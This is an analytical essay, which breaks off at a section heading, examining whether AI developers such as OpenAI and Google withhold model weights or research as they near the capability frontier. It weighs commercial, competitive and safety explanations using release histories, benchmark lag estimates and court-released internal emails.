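# Do AI developers stop releasing model weights as they near the frontier? The precedents from OpenAI to Meta

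## What does an AI developer withhold when it closes a model?

An AI language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by having a computer adjust the weights over and over until the model does its job well. The weights then hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that publishes its weights gives away the product of that investment.

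When a developer closes a model, as many have, it keeps the weights private, and people use the model through the developer's own products or through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's or a partner's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Developers released models openly before they began closing them. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay from a software analyst firm, traces open release back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and counts OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 among the early open models.

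Several developers that once shared freely later began sharing less. The best-known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google; Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. However, in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

### What a person can do with the weights

A customer of an API sends in text and gets text back. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, so private data never has to leave them. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that they can shrink the model to fit cheaper hardware, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into software that acts on its own, and pass the result on to others. They can do all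 of this without the developer's help or knowledge.

API customers sometimes get some of the same freedom. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5, but it keeps the weights. The difference matters a good deal to scientists. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) identified more than 250 publications that used models in ways that required access to the weights.

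A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, limit how many requests they send, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. It loses these controls over any copy that someone has downloaded. Bengio and colleagues point out that Hugging Face and GitHub, two websites where developers post models and code, can take a model down, and that this deters many casual users. A determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

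Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, treats this loss of control as a safety problem. Supporters of open weights see it as the attraction, because no single company then decides who may use a model or how.

A company can't recall weights it has already released, so it can close only its next model. But it can release a closed model's weights at any time, and this asymmetry alone gives an undecided company some reason to wait.

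### Weights, licences and research papers

People use "closing" loosely for three decisions that a developer can make separately. It can withhold the weights. It can leave the weights up for download but tighten the licence, which governs who may use them and for what. Or it can cut back its research disclosure by publishing less about the architecture, data, training method and computing power used to build the model.

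Harbour, an invented company, makes a model that translates medical notes. It once let anyone download the model, and a hospital ran it on its own computers.

- **Withholding the weights.** Harbour offers the next version only through a paid API, while still publishing a full paper on how it trained it. The hospital now has to send its patients' notes to Harbour or stay with the old version.
- **Restricting the licence.** Harbour posts the next version for download, but any organisation with more than $1 million in yearly revenue must buy a licence. A student notices no change, and the hospital gets a bill.
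- **Cutting research disclosure.** Harbour posts the weights and lets everyone use them for free, but no longer describes its training data or methods. The hospital carries on as before. A rival laboratory that hoped to build a similar model has lost its instructions.

Real releases also combine these in different ways. A large volunteer collaboration released BLOOM in 2022 with its weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts what people may do with them. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets almost anyone use the weights of its R1 model for almost any purpose, but did not release the training data.

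This is also why "open source" is usually the wrong name for a model that people can download. The term comes from software, where it means that anyone can read, change and share a program's code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has written a version for AI. Under it, people must be free to study, modify and share a system, and to use it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe data that it has no right to share, but doesn't have to hand it over.

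Hardly any well-known model meets the definition. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about data that the definition requires. The models that do come with weights, data and code are mostly from research groups. One is OLMo, which Lambert helped build and lists among the fully open models in his Harvard guest lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026).

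Licences often fail the definition as well, and Lambert gives several current examples. A business that offers Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Meta set a similar limit for its Muse Spark Open, and it required developers who built on Llama 4, an earlier model, to put "Llama" in their versions' names. Google's terms for the first three generations of its small Gemma models let it restrict use remotely, but it released the fourth under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

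A tighter licence is a milder step than withholding the weights, because anyone willing to ignore the terms can still get the file. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these conditions and that people have mostly not followed the naming rules.

### The frontier, and how far behind it a developer is

The frontier is the level of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. A model's lag is the number of months it trails the first model to reach the same capability.

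*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lag in the most direct way, by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open model to when the developer published the open model's weights. The figure depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 more days had passed.

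All of this presupposes a score that means the same thing for an old model as for a new one. A single test can't provide it for long, because models improve until they all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round this by combining 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The three fit together like this:

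expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145 on its scale. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the steeper benchmark, ARC-AGI, and from 39% to 59% on the gentler one, WeirdML. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. Because many models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the method can rank two models that have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

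Epoch AI converts scores into a lag in months by finding, for each day, the best open-weight model and the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To test this, Epoch reruns its calculation many times on randomly resampled test results and counts the open model as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the reruns. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. The average rises to six months when Epoch requires the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

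Even the longer figure may be too short. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a wider gap on the private ones. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page lists a longer lag for cybersecurity than for general ability. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than any public score indicates.

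These figures can mislead when used to explain why companies close their models, because they describe the best open-weight model from any developer. If a company catches up with the leaders and then keeps its new weights private, the best open-weight model is now another developer's weaker one. The measured lag grows, even though the company that closed is closer to the frontier than it has ever been. Its decision should be explained by the lag of its own best model, whether or not anyone can download it.

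### The claim and its two rivals

Some observers think that openness is on its way out. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a blog post, doubts that people can go on assuming there will be reasonably competitive open-weight models. A common explanation is that companies give their models away while they are behind and stop when they catch up. In a form that evidence could contradict, the claim is this: **as a developer's lag shrinks, it restricts its best model more.**

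If that is right, a company should tighten its restrictions as it nears the frontier and relax them if it falls behind. A company counts against the claim if it publishes its best weights at or near the frontier, closes its models while falling behind, or reopens them without having fallen behind since it closed them.

The words "best model" matter because many companies keep their strongest model closed and publish the weights of smaller or older ones, a practice called tiered release. OpenAI became more open in one sense when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, but its best model stayed closed. Two days later it released GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at about 150 and gpt-oss-120b at about 141.

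A rival explanation is that developers close their models when they begin to depend on revenue from them, however close they are to the frontier. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* argues that, other things being equal, the owner of a closed model earns more from API fees in the short run. A struggling company far behind the leaders could then close its models because it needs the income, while a company near the frontier with other income could afford to stay open.

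But revenue doesn't always give a developer a reason to withhold its weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. It still planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other companies run the model. A developer that can't serve all its customers probably loses less revenue by letting other companies serve them.

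The other rival explanation is danger. Many AI companies have published safety policies that Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed some threshold, for example in helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, the company adds safeguards that it chose beforehand. It might limit the model to verified users or decline to release it publicly, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. If danger drives closure, developers close models because of what the models can do, regardless of how close the developers are to the frontier. A company that always trails by a year would reach the same threshold a year later and close then.

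In practice, the danger explanation is hard to distinguish from the main claim. Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it enables beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model far behind the frontier adds little risk because people can already get something as good, while a model at the frontier may add a lot. So a company that cared only about marginal risk could behave much like one that stops releasing weights whenever it catches up.

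Money also makes it hard to tell why a company closed its models, since a better model usually attracts more paying customers. A successful company may gain on the leaders, earn more from its models and approach a danger threshold in the same year, so its decision to close fits every explanation. Cases where these changes happened at different times are useful for separating the explanations.

The companies also restricted different things. OpenAI and Meta withheld weights, Google limited what its researchers could publish, and Stability AI changed the licences on models that people could still download. Only the OpenAI and Meta cases test the claim directly. Google's case is relevant only if "restricts its best model" includes restricting the research behind the model, and Stability AI's is relevant only if charging some users counts as a step towards closure.

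## Why did OpenAI go from releasing GPT-2 to keeping GPT-4 closed?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders promised to collaborate freely with others in the field. It first held back weights for a few months, then stopped publishing them, and only later stopped explaining how it built its models. In March 2023 it announced GPT-4, sold access to it, and refused to disclose even the model's size.

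| Model | Announced | Weights | Research disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Released | Paper |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Released in four steps, ending in November 2019 | Paper, but not the training data |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Withheld | Paper, including the model's size |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld | Test results, but not size, data or training method |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Released | Size, architecture and computing use, but not the training data |

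### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continued whatever text a person gave it, often for several coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable in early 2019. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. That February, it released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, and held back the other three.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners, lists the misuses that worried the company: fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to a bad actor. It kept the training data private too. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse,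 and to give society time to get used to such models.

OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November. This is the best-known example of staged release. Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums where people might plan misuse and gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. In May it also published text samples from all four versions so that others could build detectors before the larger weights came out.

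OpenAI published its findings with the full model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at an average of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to go ahead. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low for a detector to work alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model.

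That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the people OpenAI could observe were mostly amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues found that those who discussed misuse on public forums had little technical understanding, and thought that press coverage of the first release had prompted much of the discussion. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

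Overall, the findings don't clearly favor release, since the ease of producing propaganda and the imperfect detection of generated text are reasons to wait. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. It wrote that such results made it more cautious, but it released the next version of GPT-2 in the same announcement.

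The outside replications probably mattered more. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his too, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as deliberate defiance of OpenAI's strategy. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. The chip company Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy, since motivated people could reproduce the work.

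By November, then, releasing the full model added little risk. But OpenAI had also lost much of its lead, so the release also fits the claim that developers restrict their best model while they are ahead, and the GPT-2 case can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI gave a third reason for completing the release. It wrote that, although others had released larger models since August, it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

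According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers suspected that OpenAI's approach to releasing GPT-2 was a publicity stunt and complained that they couldn't check the results, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended the approach four years later. OpenAI did not use it for its next model.

### GPT-3 as a product

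In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all of its weights for every word. It could do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, and people struggled to tell its news articles from human ones. A competitor could learn a good deal from the paper, but OpenAI did not publish the weights. It began offering the model through an API in June and licensed it to Microsoft in September.

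When OpenAI announced its API, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Revenue would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off customers who misused the model. The second is a good reason to offer an API, but only the other two, money and safety, are reasons to withhold the weights from people who could run the model.

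OpenAI withheld even the smallest of the eight versions described in the GPT-3 paper, which suggests that money mattered. That version has 125 million parameters, about as many as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish at the start. Danger can hardly be the reason OpenAI withheld it, although a company may also leave a small model unpublished because few people would use it.

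OpenAI needed the money because donations could not cover its plans. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it realised in early 2017 how much computing power it would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from other donors, but it thought it would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed, writing in an email quoted by Fortune (2024), "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

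Much of the pressure on OpenAI to commercialize came from Microsoft, according to a court filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The filing says Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, then limited the investment to $1 billion in the hope that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft a licence to a single OpenAI model. In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion and gained the right to sell any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI, with the revenue shared between the two companies. Later, according to the same filing, Microsoft told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion.

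Musk's lawyers had an interest in making OpenAI look mercenary, so their account of Microsoft's intentions deserves some caution. The sums and licence terms they cite are easier to check, so inventing them would have been riskier.

Microsoft made its first investment in July 2019, before OpenAI published the two largest versions of GPT-2, so taking a big company's money did not by itself stop the releases. They stopped when OpenAI had a model that customers would pay for.

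GPT-3 also stayed closed after it had lost its lead. In the summer of 2022, the volunteers behind BLOOM published the weights of a model about as large. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 once other people could build their own, and under the same practice it would have released GPT-3 around then. The obvious difference is that GPT-3 was earning money. This doesn't contradict the main claim, which is about a developer's best model, because by 2022 OpenAI had better models than GPT-3. But a company that closed its models only because it was ahead would have little reason to keep the old ones closed.

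### What OpenAI said about GPT-4

Until 2023, OpenAI told other researchers roughly how it built its models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI did publish many test results and release the software it used for testing. It also planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

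OpenAI had a large lead to protect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The best language model from another developer, Google's U-PaLM, had scored 70.7% in a comparable test, and OpenAI's own GPT-3.5 had scored 70.0%. OpenAI had gone from level with Google to about 16 points ahead on this exam, and it disclosed less than it ever had. That fits the claim if research disclosure counts as part of openness. But the lead doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights, because it had already been doing that for almost three years.

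The report does not rank its two reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, did in an interview published the day after the launch by the technology news site The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became capable of doing more harm.

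Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to open-source AI if it is eventually going to be extremely powerful. His argument was about AGI, though people often quote his reply to explain why GPT-4 was closed.

Sutskever was even clearer a month later at a Stanford University event, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed cash from Microsoft and others, he said that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in "the competitive phase". He thought that publishing less capable models was a great thing, but that at some level of capability publishing them would become obviously irresponsible.

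Sutskever's answer is the best public evidence from the period about OpenAI's motive. He helped run the company, he was responding to a direct question, and safety would have been the more flattering answer. But he may have been speaking only for himself, since OpenAI's leaders could have agreed to close a model for different reasons.

Some observers suspected that OpenAI also feared lawsuits, since it may have trained GPT-4 on copyrighted material and artists were already suing the makers of image generators. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, mentions legal liability as a possible motive. Sutskever told Vincent that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. Fear of lawsuits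 would explain why OpenAI hid its data, but it is a poor explanation for hiding the model's size.

Critics thought secrecy could itself make the model less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to predict where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have driven in snow. Sutskever accepted that outside study would teach people more about the models. OpenAI responded by giving selected academic and research institutions access.

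### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made a lot of internal correspondence public, so outsiders can compare these stated reasons with private ones. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. At the 2026 trial, his lawyer argued that they had failed to open-source the technology as the founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Altman said that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove the "open source" mission (KTVU, *Live updates*). The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI closed its models.

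The oldest relevant message is one Sutskever sent to Musk on 2 January 2016, when OpenAI was a few weeks old. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), a newsletter issue that reprints court documents, gives the whole thread. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had challenged Musk about the dangers of openness, and Sutskever was writing about an essay on the subject. The essay considers a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

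So as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he continued, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took "Open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, which didn't require OpenAI to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup", and copied in Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder.

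OpenAI quoted this email in its 2024 post to show that Musk knew about the plan, but in the main text it ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. Others noticed the remark, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that the company's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic.

In his email, Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to keep sharing for a while, but he didn't say that it was the only reason or the original one. Still, letting researchers publish can help an unknown laboratory recruit them. OpenAI would need that help less as it grew, because a famous laboratory with billions of dollars has other ways to attract researchers.

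Sutskever's email made the safety argument seven years before 2023, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so OpenAI did not invent it in 2023 to excuse a commercial decision. But the email was about AI powerful enough to run out of control, and in 2023 Sutskever said OpenAI's models had not yet reached the point where safety would drive the decision about releasing them. The email is therefore much weaker evidence of why OpenAI withheld GPT-3 or GPT-4 than of what Sutskever believed.

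By October 2022, OpenAI's leaders saw Stability AI as a threat. Stability had just published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and they expected it to do the same with a language model. In a 1 October email to the board, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Altman proposed building and releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does".

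Altman's main reason for an open release was that it would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He also thought that OpenAI's model would be better aligned (more likely to behave as intended) than someone else's, and he saw little real risk two and a half years after GPT-3. The shorter version of the email that Willison (2026), a software developer, posted on his blog omits these last two points, which makes Altman sound more single-minded than he was.

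The board could see that OpenAI would be giving up little. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that the company had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board that summer, according to Heath. Altman was offering to give away a model with the abilities of one from 2020 while OpenAI prepared to sell a far better one.

Heath also quotes messages from 2022 between Sutskever, fellow senior leader Mira Murati, and others. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to reach the growing number of developers eager to build things, which she thought would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks to respond to a similar release that Stability was about to make, writing that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

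Sutskever's messages can be reconciled with his remark, about five months later, that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise. He told the Stanford audience that publishing weaker models was fine. The public interviews leave out that he also saw an open release as a way to damage a rival.

These messages complicate the idea that a company closes its models once it depends on revenue from them. OpenAI was earning money from its API and negotiating a $10 billion investment with Microsoft, and its chief executive still saw a commercial reason to publish weights. A company can have commercial reasons both to keep its best model closed and to release a weaker one. The best model brings in customers. A model several steps down brings in less, and giving it away leaves competitors with less to sell.

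None of these messages records the decision to withhold GPT-3 or GPT-4. Lawyers on both sides chose their exhibits to win a case, so the messages that attracted attention may not be typical. It is safest to conclude only that in 2022, people at the top of OpenAI discussed open release largely as a way to compete, and that safety came up mainly when they thought the risk was low.

OpenAI didn't carry out Altman's plan. It launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after his email, and didn't release its next open-weight language models for almost three years. Why it dropped the idea is unclear.

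### The partial return in 2025

Altman changed his public position soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. On 31 January a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights and publishing research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman said OpenAI was discussing this and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* reports that he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed.

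Two months later he announced an open model. Fortune (2025) called it an about-face, although OpenAI had released Whisper, an open speech recogniser, in 2022. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the company was not short of money or customers.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for each fragment of text, so it takes little computing power for its size. It fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have, and is close to what Altman had proposed to the board in 2022.

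OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the two models with three of the company's closed reasoning models. The larger gpt-oss model beat o3-mini, then six months old, and came close to o4-mini, then less than four months old. On a general-knowledge exam translated into 14 languages, it averaged 81.3%, against 80.7% for o3-mini, 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3, the strongest of the three. It nearly matched o3 on a set of health conversations. OpenAI was therefore releasing a model far closer to its best than the GPT-3-level model it had considered releasing in 2022, though GPT-5 widened the gap again two days later.

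OpenAI also disclosed more about gpt-oss than it had about GPT-4. It gave the number of layers and parameters, and said that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. It said much less about the data, only that it contained trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. It described the later stages of training only as similar to those it used for o3.

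OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing gpt-oss were mostly about its benefits, such as better health information in places where cost and privacy matter. It released the weights after tests in which even a deliberately modified version stayed below its danger thresholds. Competition was probably a reason too, given Altman's argument in 2022 and the timing of his remarks about DeepSeek. By August, anyone who wanted a strong open-weight model could get one from a Chinese company, so OpenAI could win those users back without giving away much that they couldn't get elsewhere. No internal message about the decision has surfaced to confirm this.

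In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models built to classify content according to rules the user writes. OpenAI returned to open weights while it was still at or near the frontier, but only through tiered release. Nobody outside the company and its partners has been able to download its best language model since 2020, when it kept GPT-3's weights closed.

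## What did Google stop publishing in 2023, and why?

OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer (the "T" in GPT), a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most earlier language models read a text one word at a time. A Transformer compares each word with many others at once to work out which ones affect its meaning. Because training doesn't have to process words one after another, developers can spread it over many chips and use far more text. In a review of the company's year, Google executives Dean, Hassabis and Manyika (2023) still described the Transformer as central to the most advanced models.

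DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, had a similar reputation for publishing. Sifted, a news site about European startups, reports that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022.

### Google withheld weights before it withheld papers

Google also released the weights of some of its language models, including BERT, a 2018 model for interpreting text, and T5, a 2019 model that turns one piece of text into another. It withheld the weights of larger models, including LaMDA, which it built for conversation, and PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. But it still published papers that gave their sizes and described their training data. In October 2022, a Google paper presented improved versions of both T5 and PaLM, and Google released the weights only for T5. Google was therefore already practising tiered release before it changed its policy on papers in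 2023.

| Model | Announced | Weights | Research disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | Released | Full paper |
| T5 | October 2019 | Released | Full paper and training data |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | Withheld | Paper, including the model's size |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Withheld | Paper, including size and mix of data |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Withheld | Test results, but not size |
| Gemini | December 2023 | Withheld | Test results, but not the size of the larger versions |
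| Gemma | February 2024 | Released | Size and architecture, but not the training data |

Google publicly gave safety as a reason for limiting access to its models. In an interview in early November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, one of its research leaders, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT four weeks later. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, for selected testers, with a public launch due within weeks (Fortune, 2023). This suggests that a competitor's success affected how long Google was willing to wait, though the launch doesn't contradict what Ghahramani said, because Google could still put controls on Bard.

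### The rule on papers

In May 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told his staff in February to hold back their work. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. According to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, the new rule let researchers publish only after Google had had the chance to use their findings in its products. Google also changed how it evaluated AI products so that it could launch them sooner. Engström (2023), writing for the Swedish technology site Feber, called the publication rule a reversal of Google's usual practice of publishing papers first and releasing products later.

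The *Post* relied on unnamed people who knew about the meeting. FOX Business asked Google for comment but printed no reply. Without an official text, it is hard to know how many papers the rule covered or who could grant exceptions. The closest thing to a public answer is a review that Dean co-wrote that December, which says that Google contributes to the field by "publishing much of our work" and counts more than 500 papers so far that year. Publishing "much" of its work is compatible with the reported rule. So are the 500 papers, if Google applied the rule only to work with commercial value or if researchers had submitted many of them before February.

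Google published the BERT paper in October 2018 and began using the model in its search engine a year later. Under the 2023 rule, other researchers might have had to wait that extra year for the paper, though Google might have deployed BERT sooner if publication depended on it.

In one respect Google went further than the reported rule required. In May 2023 it announced PaLM 2, which it was already building into Bard and other products, but the technical report withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture. A year earlier Google had disclosed the original PaLM's size and training data. If papers only had to wait for products, Google could have published everything about PaLM 2. The most visible thing Google stopped publishing in 2023 was the details of how it built its best language model, two months after OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.

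### Stricter vetting at DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research group Dean had helped found, to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it even harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

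They described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never came out, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said.

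Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. DeepMind did not deny the embargo in this reply. On paper, a six-month wait for some work is milder than the 2023 rule that everything must wait for a product, but it is unclear whether the embargo replaced that rule or was added to it.

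Researchers said that DeepMind also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A competitor can't build a better model by learning that Gemini did badly on a test, so withholding that result protects Google's reputation rather than its techniques. It also harms the public more than delaying an engineering trick does, because customers and safety researchers need to know where models fail. Suppressing a paper about OpenAI's flaws doesn't help Google compete in any obvious way, but perhaps the company wanted to avoid a public exchange of criticism.

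DeepMind's employment contracts may make it harder for this kind of information to come out in other ways. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes staff objecting to clauses that forbid them to disparage the company. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

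Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its second version won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. She may be overstating the effect, since the reported embargo applied to generative AI papers that Google considered strategic. But DeepMind had already become more guarded about AlphaFold. It published a paper on the third version in May 2024 without the code. After scientists complained, it released the code that November, with the weights available only to academics.

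### Did Google publish less?

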